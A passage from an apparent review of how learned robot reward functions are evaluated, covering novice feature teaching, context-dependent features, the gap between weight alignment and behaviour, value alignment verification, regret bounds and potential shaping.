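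For the real arm, Hwang and colleagues also report regret, which was 45 per cent lower than the baseline's with lists from the language model and 59 per cent lower with perfect lists. To compute it, they used each learned reward to pick the best of a fixed set of test trajectories. This removes the planner as a source of error, but it also makes the test easier, because a planner that is free to search will find places where the learned reward is wrongly high, and a fixed set of sensible trajectories may not include any. The 1,200 demonstrations on the real arm came from two experts, who followed 50 assigned preferences, and nobody rated the robot's behaviour afterwards.

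Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, study features whose importance depends on the situation, such as the distance to a stove that may be on or off. Both methods they compare learn from a person's choices between two states. Theirs asks in which state the robot better respects one named feature, while the baseline, which learns a shared representation from many training tasks, asks which state the person prefers overall. Because the questions are similar, comparing the methods by number of answers is fairer than comparing them by number of states in two different kinds of recording, but their method is again given the feature that each answer is about. The simulated people also answer according to linear combinations of context-dependent features, which is the form their method assumes. With these simulated people, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that their method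 reaches the same accuracy as the baseline with a tenth of the preference queries. They also ran an in-person study in which twelve participants taught the robot their own contextual preferences rather than ones written by the experimenters.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the most recent of the three, returns to a fixed list of features. In its example, a demonstrator wants the cup kept away from the laptop but is too busy keeping it upright to show this consistently. The cup's distance from the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next, and under standard MaxEnt IRL this variation counts as indifference. The robot looks for features that vary more than expected if she had been attending to them, names those features and asks for further demonstrations. In effect, it checks whether the demonstrations show everything she cares about. The FERL experiments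 could assume this because their expert knew the ground truth and took care to demonstrate every part of it.

Merker and colleagues compare ways of asking for data, including questions about randomly chosen features, so they keep the form of the reward fixed. They also had people teach a real robot arm. Participants gave more informative demonstrations when the robot named the features it was unsure about than when they had no guidance or only watched the robot move.

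## The same arm taught by novices in a simulator

Most robot owners will not know how the learning algorithm works, and the expert results don't show whether such people can give usable feature traces. Bobu and colleagues tested this in the online study that replaced their planned sessions with the real arm. Participants moved a simulated arm by dragging it with a cursor. The twelve volunteers, eleven of them men, were 18 to 30 years old and came from the campus community. All had a technical background, so they were novices only at using the method.

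### Thirty traces with a mouse

Participants first received an instruction video and a manual with examples of good and bad traces. In a ten-minute practice round, the experimenters showed them a feature, the horizontal distance from a person, as a cloud of 10,000 points coloured by feature value. Each participant gave ten traces for it. The experimenters then used a picture of what the robot had learned to point out what had gone right and wrong. Everyone declined a second attempt. Participants then taught the table, laptop and personal-space features with ten traces each, and got no feedback until they had finished all three.

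Bobu and colleagues measured how far each learned feature was from the true one and compared the novices' results with those of two other groups of networks. The first group was twelve untrained networks per feature. For the second, the researchers recorded 20 traces per feature in the simulator themselves, drew twelve sets of ten traces and trained a network on each set.

The novices' features were much closer to the experts' than to the untrained networks. The type of input had a large effect overall (F(2, 103) = 132.8), and both novices and experts beat the untrained networks with p < .0001. An untrained network is a low bar, since it has received no information about the feature at all. But the novice results come from twelve different people, which makes them better evidence about people in general than the earlier experiments with one expert. (The analysis still treats each person's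 three features as independent, which overstates the amount of data somewhat.)

The novices had larger errors than the experts, but the difference was not significant (p = .0964). Bobu and colleagues say that this doesn't establish that the two groups taught equally well. A p-value above .05 means that chance could plausibly account for the gap, either because the gap is small or because the experiment is too small to measure it precisely.

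The 95 per cent confidence interval implied by the p-value runs from novices being better than experts by about 14 per cent of the observed gap to novices being worse by 2.1 times that gap. The test corrects for comparing three pairs of groups. If Bobu and colleagues had planned to compare only novices and experts, the same data would have given a p-value of about .04.

To show equivalence, they would have had to choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. Such a limit is hard to choose for a feature alone, because the feature's errors matter only through their effect on the reward that uses it.

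### What the participants thought

After teaching, the participants answered eight questions on a seven-point scale. They then saw pictures of their learned features and answered the same eight questions plus three more. They generally found it easy to think of traces and believed they had taught successfully. After seeing the pictures, they thought the robot had learned the correct features. The evidence that teaching took little effort, time or stress was weaker, and Bobu and colleagues warn that study participants may be inclined to answer positively.

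Several participants blamed the interface. One had a clear idea of what to show the robot but "found it frustrating doing that with a mouse", and another thought moving a real arm by hand would have been a lot easier. A mouse moves in two dimensions, which makes it hard to judge distances in a three-dimensional scene.

Bobu and colleagues also checked whether people could tell how well they had taught by comparing participants who did better than average on all three features with the rest. Even before seeing the pictures, the better teachers were more certain that the robot had learned correctly (p = .001). They also rated themselves as more successful and the teaching as easier (both p = .02). Bobu and colleagues ran this test for every question, and with eight or more questions, only the first result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. Still, that result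 suggests that people have some idea of whether their traces worked, which would be useful to a robot that has no ground truth to check against.

### From novice features to rewards

Bobu and colleagues then built rewards from the novices' features and compared them with deep MaxEnt IRL, again by reward accuracy. Giving pushes or full demonstrations would have been very difficult in the simulator, so they reused the expert's recordings from the real arm. Deep MaxEnt IRL learned from the expert's demonstrations. FERL used the novices' features but learned how to combine them from the expert's pushes or demonstrations, so no novice taught a complete reward.

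With one feature missing, FERL was clearly more accurate than the baseline (F(1, 62) = 41.2, p < .0001). The 62 degrees of freedom are consistent with 36 rewards from the novices' features, one per person and task, and 30 from the baseline. The choice of method accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation that the task does not explain. The FERL results cover twelve teachers, but the baseline still depends on one expert's demonstrations.

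When the robot had to learn every feature from scratch, the advantage was no longer significant. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to the noise in the novices' features, which accumulates when a reward combines several of them.

Including a correct feature may matter as much as the accumulation of errors across learned features. Suppose every feature ranges from 0 to 1, each learned feature has a mean squared error of 0.04, and the reward is an unweighted sum. With one known and one learned feature, the sum has an error of 0.04 and ranges from 0 to 2. Rescaling it to between 0 and 1 divides the squared error by 4, leaving 0.01. A reward with only one learned feature has an error of 0.04. With three learned features whose errors are independent and average zero, the errors add up to 0.12, and rescaling divides this by 9, leaving about 0.013. But if a participant misjudges depth in the same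 way for all three, the errors reinforce each other and the rescaled error is 0.04. In practice, noisy features can also lead the robot to learn the wrong weights.

As with novices and experts, failing to find a difference here doesn't prove there is none. The test also pools all three tasks, including the one-feature task that Bobu and colleagues designed to be easy for the baseline. They report a separate analysis without that task for the expert's behaviour results, but not for these.

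Bobu and colleagues advise taking the result "with a grain of salt", because the baseline had only expert data from the physical robot while their method used data from novices in a simulator. They are optimistic that the advantage would be clearer if people taught the real arm.

This is a reasonable defence against the conclusion that FERL does not work for novices. The comparison changes the method, the teacher and the interface at once, so the method could have a real advantage even if the results tie. Novice demonstrations might well have made the baseline worse, particularly since its results already varied considerably with the choice of demonstrations.

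But the reply is not evidence that FERL helps novices who teach a reward from scratch. FERL did better despite the same handicap when only one feature was missing. The simulator alone doesn't explain the novices' errors either, because experts' traces in the same simulator produced features about as accurate as those from the real arm. Separating the explanations would require novices to give both traces and demonstrations on the real arm, which the study did not include.

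In the conference paper, Bobu and colleagues reported only the experiment with one missing feature and concluded that FERL outperforms deep MaxEnt IRL even with imperfect features. The from-scratch experiment in the later article limits that conclusion to robots that already have most of the features they need.

### What the participants saw

None of the twelve participants watched the arm act on a reward built from their features. The study therefore tests *teachability*, whether people can convey a feature to the robot, and not whether the arm does what they want when it acts on the finished reward. Success in one does not guarantee success in the other. The experimenters had defined the laptop feature as reaching zero at thirty centimetres. A participant who wanted the arm to stay half a metre from her own laptop would have scored best by teaching the experimenters' distance, and the arm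 would then have passed too close for her liking. A feature with large errors in places the arm never visits could still produce a path she is happy with.

The follow-up experiments did not measure behaviour by computer either. With expert data, FERL's advantage was much less clear in the robot's movements than in the reward values. Its advantage in reward accuracy with novice data could shrink in the same way once a planner turns the rewards into movements.

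The experimenters also chose which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether people can teach features they know only implicitly, as they would have to when something about the robot's movement bothers them. A person might not know how to give a trace for something as abstract as comfort. One of their suggestions for future work is to show people examples of the behaviour a new feature leads to and let them accept or reject it, which would have the teacher evaluate the feature as well.

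### Features that depend on the situation

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (the 2025 work on stoves that may be on or off) let participants teach their own preferences but kept those participants separate from the tests of reward accuracy. Their method starts with hand-written features and learns a *calibrated* version of each, which maps the original feature and the full state to a new value between 0 and 1. For example, if the stove is off, the calibrated stove feature should have the same value at every distance.

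The accuracy tests used simulated people in three scenes, in which the arm holds a block, a cup or a utensil. Each scene has three features and two properties that can change their importance: the heat of the stove, and the weight of the block, fullness of the cup or sharpness of the utensil. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues wrote seven calibrated features as the ground truth. The one for the stove is

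φ′ = 1 if h = 0, and otherwise (φ + 1)² + 2(h − 1)² − 3, cut off below 0 and above 1

where φ is the distance from the stove and h is its heat, both on a scale from 0 to 1. At full heat, φ′ stays at 0 until the distance reaches 0.73 and then climbs to 1 at the maximum distance. At half heat, it begins to rise at 0.58 and reaches 1 at 0.87.

A simulated person's reward is a weighted sum of three such features, with weights of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At least one weight is negative in 98 of the 125 possible combinations, which can describe someone who wants a sharp knife close to a person. These rewards test whether the method can adapt to any preference, including many that few people hold. The simulated people are very consistent. When two states differ by 0.1 in reward, they choose the better one 88 per cent of the time, and at a difference of 0.3 they almost never choose the worse one.

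Both methods first received 100 answers if the situation affected one feature, or 300 if it affected all three. They then learned ten new rewards from a few more answers. The score is the percentage of up to 1,000 pairs of test states that the learned reward puts in the right order, so guessing would give about 50. The table shows the results when all three features depend on the situation, using the best version of the baseline in each case.

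| Scene | Calibrated features, 5 answers | Baseline, 5 answers | Calibrated features, 10 answers | Baseline, 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 80.8 | 74.2 | 84.8 | 77.3 |
| Cup | 80.7 | 71.4 | 82.4 | 72.6 |
| Utensil | 79.3 | 75.4 | 82.3 | 77.5 |

With five answers, the advantage is 4 to 9 percentage points in these tests and 6 to 15 points when only one feature depends on the situation. In the one-feature tests, the method is given that feature and uses all 100 early answers to learn about it. The baseline must infer the feature from general preferences, and the version that trains on 50 different rewards gets only two answers for each. This extra information probably explains part of the larger gap. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues did not handicap the baseline in other ways, since they gave it a more flexible reward network than their own and reported its best variant.

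The scores also don't reflect an important failure. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that the learned features did not capture that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off or the cup is empty, although the cold stove is their opening example. They explain that randomly chosen comparisons can fail to cover important parts of the state space. The stove's heat varied continuously between 0 and 1, so the stove was exactly off in practically none of the randomly generated states. The test states came from the same set, so a robot could score well and still make pointless detours around a cold stove. Even if the test included states with the stove off, it would not show these detours, because it only ranks separate states and involves no planned movement.

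### Twelve people with their own preferences

The real participants were seven women and five men aged 22 to 65, who each spent 70 to 90 minutes in the laboratory. They wrote down how the stove's heat should affect the robot's distance from it, and how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person. After a practice round, they answered 100 questions about each feature, each time comparing two simulated states. They then inspected four unlabelled versions of the feature: the original and three trained on their first 25, first 50 and all 100 answers.

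The twelve participants rated how well each version matched their preferences on four questions, for a total between 4 and 28. The average total was 12.3 for the original feature, 19.4 after 25 answers, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100. All three trained versions scored significantly higher than the original, and the version trained on 50 answers scored higher than the one trained on 25. The analysis compares ratings within each participant, so the independent units are the twelve people.

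The original feature was easy to recognise because it stays the same in every situation. Participants could see this by moving a slider from a cold stove to a hot one. One of the four questions was whether the learned relationship responded to their input, so this version was almost certain to get a low rating. The improvement from 25 to 50 answers is better evidence that the robot was learning something specific to each person.

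This is a better test of teachability than a comparison with the experimenters' definition, because the participants decided for themselves what counted as correct. Their preferences also differed. Seven gave the same general rule for the stove, that the robot should stay further away when the stove is hotter, and the other five each had their own version. One wanted the robot to keep its distance whenever the stove was on at all, and another made an exception for a spatula. The simulated people all used a single stove formula, so their accuracy scores apply to only one of these rules.

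Like those who taught the laptop feature, the participants judged pictures. They saw 5,000 coloured points showing the value of one feature at different positions of the robot's hand. One question asked whether the learned relationship matched their expectations for how the robot "should behave in different contexts", but they had to imagine that behaviour. Nobody asked them how to weigh distance from the stove against distance from the person, so there was no complete reward from which a planner could produce a movement for them to watch.

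## Driving and serving tasks: accurate weights and poor behaviour

In the coffee experiments, FERL's advantage was large in the reward values and much smaller in the arm's movements. Wilde and Alonso-Mora studied how weakly the two can be related in a simpler setting, where the reward is a weighted sum of features the robot already has, so it only has to learn the weights. Most of the measures they reviewed are either *parameter-based*, like weight alignment, or *reward-based*, like regret and the reward ratio (behaviour accuracy).

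Researchers had already noticed that the two kinds of measure can disagree. Wilde's earlier paper *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) listed shortcomings of alignment and proposed an error based on the planned path instead. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) reported regret alongside alignment, because badly aligned weights can still produce nearly the right behaviour. Wilde and Alonso-Mora's analysis also covers the more dangerous case, in which well-aligned weights produce bad behaviour.

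### Equal alignment, different paths

The first example is a robot that drives at constant speed along a *Dubins path*, which consists of straight lines and circular arcs. The planner can choose the radius of the turns within limits. The reward has two features, path length and jerk, which measures how abruptly the acceleration changes. Both enter the reward as negative numbers because the user wants a short, smooth path. The true weights are (0.5, 0.5), and the two estimates are (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4).

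Each estimate is off by 0.1 in both weights, so the two have the same mean squared error, 0.01, and the same alignment:

(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) / (√0.5 × √0.52) = 0.98

The paths they produce are different, however. The table shows the results for two scenes with different goals.

| Weights | Reward, scene 1 | Regret, scene 1 | Ratio, scene 1 | Reward, scene 2 | Regret, scene 2 | Ratio, scene 2 |
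|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), true | −5.84 | 0 | 1 | −3.39 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | −5.92 | 0.08 | 0.98 | −3.56 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | −6.36 | 0.52 | 0.92 | −3.39 | 0 | 1 |

(Because the rewards are negative, Wilde and Alonso-Mora invert the ratio, so that 1 is the best score and worse scores are lower. Their published table gives the last ratio as 0.1 and the squared error of the true weights as 0.01. Both are apparently misprints, since equal rewards imply a ratio of 1 and the true weights have no error.)

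In the first scene, (0.6, 0.4) loses more than six times as much reward as (0.4, 0.6). In the second, (0.6, 0.4) does as well as the true weights and (0.4, 0.6) does worse. An experimenter who tested only in the first scene would have picked the wrong estimate for the second. The losses in both scenes are small, though, at most 8 per cent as measured by the ratio.

### How small errors in the weights become large losses

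The losses can be much larger. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that regret has no upper limit unless the alignment is exactly 1.

Suppose a planner must choose between two trajectories, A with feature counts (−100, 0) and B with feature counts (0, −149). The estimated weights (0.6, 0.4) give A a reward of −60 and B a reward of −59.6, so the planner chooses B. Under the true weights, A's reward is −50 and B's is −74.5, so the robot loses 24.5 points. If all the feature counts were ten times as large, the planner would still choose B and the alignment would still be 0.98, but the loss would be 245 points.

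A gradual change in the weights can cause a sudden change in the planner's path. If the two weights sum to 1, the planner chooses A when the first weight is below 0.598 and B when it is above. The estimate (0.1, 0.9) therefore leads to the best trajectory, A, although its alignment is only 0.78, while (0.6, 0.4) is just above the threshold and leads to B. Similarly, many different weights produce the same tight path around one side of an obstacle, until the weight on path length is high enough for the planner to switch to the other side.

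This regret is unlimited partly because it depends on the units of the features. Scaling up the features increases the regret but leaves the ratio at 50/74.5, or 0.67. When all the features are costs and all the weights are positive, the proportional errors in the weights limit how low the ratio can go. The estimate (0.6, 0.4) overstates the first weight by a factor of 1.2 and understates the second by a factor of 1.25, so the chosen trajectory can cost at most 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5 times as much as the best one.

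Alignment can be high even when a small weight has a large proportional error. If the true weights are (1, 0.1) and the learned weights are (1, 0), the alignment is 0.995, but the robot ignores the second feature. Between trajectories with feature counts (−100, 0) and (−99, −10,000), it chooses the second because it scores one point higher on the first feature. The true rewards are −100 and −1,099, so the ratio is 0.09. A feature with a small weight can still determine whether a trajectory is acceptable if its count is occasionally very large.

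Errors in the trajectories' rewards indicate the possible loss better than errors in the weights do. In the example with A and B, the estimate makes A look 10 points worse than it is and B 14.9 points better, so the loss can't exceed 24.9. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) prove a general result of this kind in *Value Alignment Verification*. Suppose the learned reward is within δ of the true reward in every state, and a reward one step later counts for γ times as much. A robot that maximises the learned reward then has a regret of at most 2δ/(1 − γ) in any environment. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.2. The reward accuracy that Bobu and colleagues report for the coffee arm doesn't give this guarantee, because an average can hide large errors in a few states.

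### From one scene to another

Reward-based measures score the behaviour itself, but only in the scenes where the experimenter runs the planner. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove in their second theorem that if a robot's weights are not exactly right, the ratio can be arbitrarily close to zero in a new scene, even when the robot does well in a training scene.

The estimate (1, 0) from the previous example illustrates this. Let the second feature be closeness to people, and suppose nobody is near the robot in the training scene. Every trajectory then has the same count for that feature, so the planner makes the best choice and gets a ratio of 1. In a test scene with people, the planner chooses between trajectories with feature counts (−100, 0) and (−99, −10,000). It picks the second because the estimate gives closeness no weight, and the ratio falls to 0.09. Larger counts would bring it closer to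 zero. More demonstrations in the training scene would not help, because they contain no information about the second weight.

### Random weights in three tasks

Wilde and Alonso-Mora ran experiments on three tasks to find out whether these problems arise outside constructed examples. The first was navigation along Dubins paths, with closeness to people as a third feature. The second was driving in a simulator, with four features: speed, closeness to another car, position in the lane and orientation on the road. In the third, a robot arm served a drink, and eight features described the choice of drink and how the arm moved past a plate and a stove. The serving trajectories came from the real robot Wilde and colleagues had used in their work on slider feedback.

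Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew 100 random weight vectors, with every weight between 0 and 1. They used some of these as the true weights of simulated users and all 100 as estimates that a robot might have learned, so the experiments involved no reward learning. For each user and scene, they calculated the correlation between alignment and the reward ratio across the estimates. They repeated this with 40 random seeds, giving 1,000 combinations of user and scene. They also calculated the correlation between the reward ratio in a training scene and that in other scenes.

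The table gives the mean correlations. The Pearson coefficient measures how close the relationship between two scores is to a straight line, and the Spearman coefficient measures how closely they agree on the order of the estimates.

| Task | Alignment and ratio, Pearson | Alignment and ratio, Spearman | Training and test ratio, Pearson | Training and test ratio, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
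| Driving | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Drink serving | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With a Pearson coefficient of 0.45, a straight line accounts for about 20 per cent of the variation. The individual results also vary widely. In the navigation task, the Pearson correlation between alignment and the ratio was anywhere from −0.30 to 0.96, depending on the user and scene. In some cases alignment was a good guide. In others, most estimates with an alignment above 0.5 were close to optimal, so alignment made them look worse than they were. There were also cases where even a high alignment went with poor behaviour. For one navigation user, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 had a ratio below 0.25. (The plots rescale the ratio, so this probably means that the paths were closer to the worst in the sample than to the best, not that they were four times as costly as the optimal one.)

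Wilde and Alonso-Mora conclude that reward in training is not a reliable indicator of reward in other scenes, and describe the correlations for navigation and driving as weak. For driving, this is true of the Pearson coefficient but not of the rank correlation, which has a mean of 0.76 and a median of 0.83. An estimate that did better than another in one driving scene usually did better in other driving scenes too, though not by a consistent margin. This may be partly because almost all the estimates were close to optimal in some of the scenes. The rank order is enough to tell which of two methods learns better weights, but predicting how much reward a robot will lose in a new scene also requires the values.

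In the drink-serving task, performance transferred well on average, but the Pearson correlation was as low as −0.21 in the worst case.

### Would learned weights do better?

A learning algorithm searches for weights that explain what the person did, so its remaining errors tend to be ones that made little difference to the behaviour it learned from. In the example with A and B, learning that the user prefers A rules out (0.6, 0.4) but not (0.1, 0.9). Learned weights may therefore combine poor alignment with good behaviour more often than random weights do, and good alignment with poor behaviour less often, at least in the training scene.

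The slider experiments fit this expectation. Wilde and colleagues simulated 71 sets of preferences in a version of the driving task with ten features. The simulated users either moved a slider or chose between two trajectories, with the option of calling them equal. The robot selected the pairs at random, by *information gain* (how much the answer should reveal about the weights), or by *maximum regret* (showing two trajectories, each optimal for one plausible set of weights but bad if the other set is right). The table shows the results after 20 questions.

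| Selection of questions | Answer | Alignment | Reward ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Choice | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Information gain | Slider | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Maximum regret | Choice | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Maximum regret | Slider | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Random | Choice | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Random | Slider | 0.75 | 0.97 |

With maximum regret and a slider, the robot found optimal trajectories at an alignment of only 0.76. With information gain and choices, the alignment was slightly higher, but the robot lost 3 per cent of the reward. Ranking these two methods by alignment would therefore put them in the wrong order. However, all six methods collected at least 94 per cent of the available reward, so none came close to the worst case. The scores apparently come from the same driving scene as the questions, so they provide little evidence about transfer to other scenes.

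For the drink-serving task, Wilde and colleagues also ran experiments with real people, 18 in one and 14 in another. For each method, participants answered ten questions online, then watched whichever of 120 recorded trajectories scored highest under the learned reward. They rated how well it fitted their preferences from 1 to 5, so they evaluated the result as well as providing the data.

Rewards learned from sliders predicted the participants' answers to ten further questions better than rewards learned from choices (p < .001). Predicting held-out answers belongs to a third class in Wilde and Alonso-Mora's review and, like test probability, needs no ground truth. But the participants' ratings of the resulting trajectories did not differ significantly between sliders and choices, although with so few participants the ratings could have missed a modest difference. When the robot selected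 its questions at random, participants rated the trajectories learned from choices slightly higher.

### Choosing the test scenes

Machine learning researchers usually check for transfer by testing in several new scenes, but random scenes can miss rare failures. If a reward fails badly in one scene out of 50, a test with 20 random scenes will miss the problem two times in three, and a test with 100 will miss it 13 per cent of the time. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest actively searching for the scenes where the learned reward does worst, which could bound the error in any test scene. They also suggest adjusting the weights after learning. The robot would use the weights with the best worst-case result in the test scenes, chosen from all those that do equally well in training. Wilde and Alonso-Mora tested neither suggestion, and they acknowledge that their planning problems were fairly simple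 and that they did not study how common these failures are in published work.

A robot can also take the later scenes into account while it is still learning. Information gain treats uncertainty about every weight as equally important, even if some weights hardly affect the robot's behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes choosing the question that should bring the remaining candidate rewards closest to agreement about behaviour, such as how to rank a set of trajectories. These trajectories can come from the place where the robot will work, even if the person answers questions about a simulator. Ellis and colleagues report an improvement of up to 85 per cent over information gain in learning rewards that transfer to new domains.

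### A driving test for robots

Brown and colleagues propose testing directly whether a robot behaves well enough, instead of measuring how close its weights are to the true ones. They call a policy *ε-value aligned* if, from every possible starting state, it earns at most ε less true reward than the best policy. A policy therefore fails if it falls short from even one starting state, however good its average. They compare their procedure, *value alignment verification*, to a driving test, with a short set of questions that can be put to any robot.

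For exact alignment (ε = 0), the tester takes each state, pairs an optimal action with a worse one and subtracts the feature counts that would follow the worse action from those that would follow the optimal one. The robot passes if its weights give every such difference a positive reward. In the example with A and B, there is only one difference, (−100, 149), so the robot passes if

−100w₁ + 149w₂ > 0

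The weights (0.1, 0.9) give 124.1 and pass, while (0.6, 0.4) give −0.4 and fail. Both verdicts are correct, whereas alignment ranked (0.6, 0.4) higher. To pass, the result must be strictly positive, because weights of (0, 0) would give 0 and make the robot indifferent, so it might choose B.

Many of these comparisons are redundant in a larger problem, and Brown and colleagues remove them by linear programming. Two questions were enough for a small grid world with a goal, ordinary ground and water. One checks that the robot prefers reaching the goal to crossing more ground, and the other checks that it prefers crossing ground to crossing water.

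If nobody can write down the true weights, the tester can collect a person's preferences between pairs of trajectories and check whether the robot's reward function ranks the pairs the same way. Brown and colleagues tried this in the driving simulator. With a simulated person, the best tests classified all the candidate rewards correctly, and one of these tests needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72 per cent.

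These tests assume that the robot maximises a weighted sum of features it shares with the person. Without such an assumption, no finite number of observed actions proves that a policy is aligned. A robot that chooses at random between a right and a wrong action would pass a ten-question test about once in a thousand attempts.

Brown and colleagues also prove that two test environments can be enough to verify alignment in every environment with the same states and the same true reward. The proof assumes that the tester knows the true reward and sees the robot's complete policy in both environments. It also assumes that the tester can invent any actions and any consequences for them, which is impossible in a real kitchen. Because the result depends on these specially designed environments, it does not contradict Wilde and Alonso-Mora's second theorem.

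### Bounds on regret without a ground truth

A robot that doesn't know the true reward can still calculate how much it would lose under each reward the person might plausibly have. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) develops a bound on this loss. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) uses the bound to let a robot decide when it has seen enough demonstrations.

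The calculation starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible weights before any demonstration. Trinh and colleagues use a uniform one. Each demonstrated action then makes some weights more probable and others less, according to how likely the person would be to choose action a in state s if those weights were hers:

exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward for taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. The sum covers all available actions b, and a higher β means a more reliable demonstrator. The formula has the same form as the MaxEnt model but applies to single actions instead of whole trajectories.

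Combining the prior with these probabilities gives the *posterior*, the distribution over weights in light of the demonstrations. A program draws a large number of weight vectors from it, say 1,000, and the robot adopts the policy that is optimal for the most probable weights. For each of the 1,000 sampled rewards, the program then calculates the policy's normalised regret:

(value of the best policy − value of the robot's policy) / (value of the best policy − value of a random policy)

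A result of 0 means the robot's policy is optimal for that reward, and 1 means it is no better than acting at random. The program sorts the results from lowest to highest. The 950th is an estimate of the level that the regret stays below with 95 per cent probability. The sample could be too favourable by chance, so Trinh and colleagues use a slightly higher result, the 961st for a sample of this size. The robot stops asking for demonstrations once that result is below a limit the person has set, such as 0.3.

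The bound can be tight even if the weights remain uncertain. Suppose the robot chooses A in the earlier example, and A is the better choice under 970 of the 1,000 sampled rewards. The bound is then zero, although the first weight ranges from 0 to 0.59 in those samples. It would also be zero if A were disastrous under the other 30, because it doesn't depend on how bad the worst few per cent are. Brown and Niekum accepted this limitation because bounds for the absolute worst case depend on rewards that are very improbable given the demonstrations, and are often too loose to be useful. Trinh and colleagues calculated that an older type of guarantee would require about 1.6 million demonstrations to ensure a normalised regret of 0.1 in their grid worlds. Their own bound came close to zero after five or six demonstrations in a small grid world, and it was almost never below the true regret.

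Checking the bound this way required a ground truth. The simulated demonstrators also fitted the method's assumptions well, since they always acted optimally. When Trinh and colleagues added mistakes to the demonstrations, the rate at which the robot wrongly declared itself ready stayed below 5 per cent until about 20 per cent of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

They also ran a study in which 11 people taught a simulated robot in a grid world and a simple driving task. The participants worked from an assigned reward in the grid world and wrote their own for driving. With the regret bound, the robot needed demonstrations in about a quarter of the states, compared with 45 to 69 per cent for two simpler stopping rules. Participants then viewed the learned policy and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched their intent. Average ratings were 4.31 and 4.15 with the regret bound and between 3.00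 and 4.00 with the other rules, but the differences were not significant. A high rating here means that the policy matched a list of weights, which may not be what the participant would want from a real car.

A robot can recalculate the bound for a new scene without more input from the person. If the training scene contained no information about closeness to people, the sampled rewards will give it different weights, and this variation will raise the bound in a scene with people. The robot would then have a warning before it moves. Trinh and colleagues did not test this use, because they calculated each bound in the environment where the demonstrations were given. They used the bound to choose where to ask for the next demonstration, a method from *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Asking in the state with the highest potential loss reduced the share of states that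 needed demonstrations by about 13 per cent.

The bound is reliable only if the model of the person is accurate. If β is too high, the robot treats careless actions as deliberate and becomes confident too early, so Trinh and colleagues suggest estimating each person's reliability before teaching begins. A missing feature is harder to notice. If the coffee arm has no feature for laptops, all 1,000 sampled rewards will treat a path over a laptop as harmless, and the bound can fall to zero while the arm carries the cup over it. Brown and colleagues, whose tests also assume shared features, suggest Bobu and colleagues' method for detecting missing features as a possible remedy.

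## Comparing reward functions without training a policy

Since 2020, researchers have proposed distances that compare two reward functions directly. Unlike weight alignment, these distances work for rewards of any form, and unlike regret, they require no planner or trained policy. Reward accuracy also has both advantages, but even after rescaling, it can count differences that don't affect behaviour.

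### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose the coffee arm has only three positions: at the start, above the laptop and at the goal. At each step, it can move to any of them or stay where it is. The true reward for each step is 0 if the arm ends up at the start, −3 if it ends up above the laptop and 3 if it ends up at the goal. A reward one step later counts half as much (γ = 0.5). Going straight to the goal and staying there earns 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6. Waiting at the start earns 0, and hovering over the laptop earns −6.

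Like doubling every reward, *potential shaping* leaves the order of these totals unchanged, though less obviously. It starts from a *potential* Φ, which can be any function that gives a number to each state, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Let the potential be 12 above the laptop and 0 elsewhere. The arm then receives 6 extra points for arriving at the laptop and loses 12 for each move that begins there. The table shows the result, along with a third reward that swaps the values of the start and the laptop.

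| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Swapped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start or goal → start | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Start or goal → laptop | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Start or goal → goal | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Laptop → start | 0 | −12 | −3 |
| Laptop → laptop | −3 | −9 | 0 |
| Laptop → goal | 3 | −9 | 3 |

The shaped reward seems to make moving over the laptop as attractive as moving to the goal, but the arm loses that advantage on the next step. Going to the goal by way of the laptop earns 3 − 4.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 0, exactly as it does under the true reward. Over a whole trajectory, the potential added on arriving at each state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every trajectory with the same start. If trajectories stop after a limited number of steps, the potential of the final state remains as well. Ng, Harada and Russell proved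 in 1999 that potential shaping never changes the best policy, whereas any other added term changes it for some reward and some environment. Engineers often add shaping because it can speed up training.

The swapped reward is the dangerous one because it would pass a test in this scene, where the arm still goes straight to the goal. But if something blocks the goal, the arm hovers over the laptop instead of waiting at the start. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example to show how a bad reward can pass a test of the resulting behaviour.

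Comparing reward values directly ranks the two rewards in the wrong order. Over the nine possible moves, the mean squared difference from the true reward is 44 for the shaped reward and 6 for the swapped one. Rescaling all rewards to run from 0 to 1, as Bobu and colleagues did, reduces the errors to 0.35 and 0.17, but the harmless shaped reward still has the larger error because rescaling doesn't remove the shaping.

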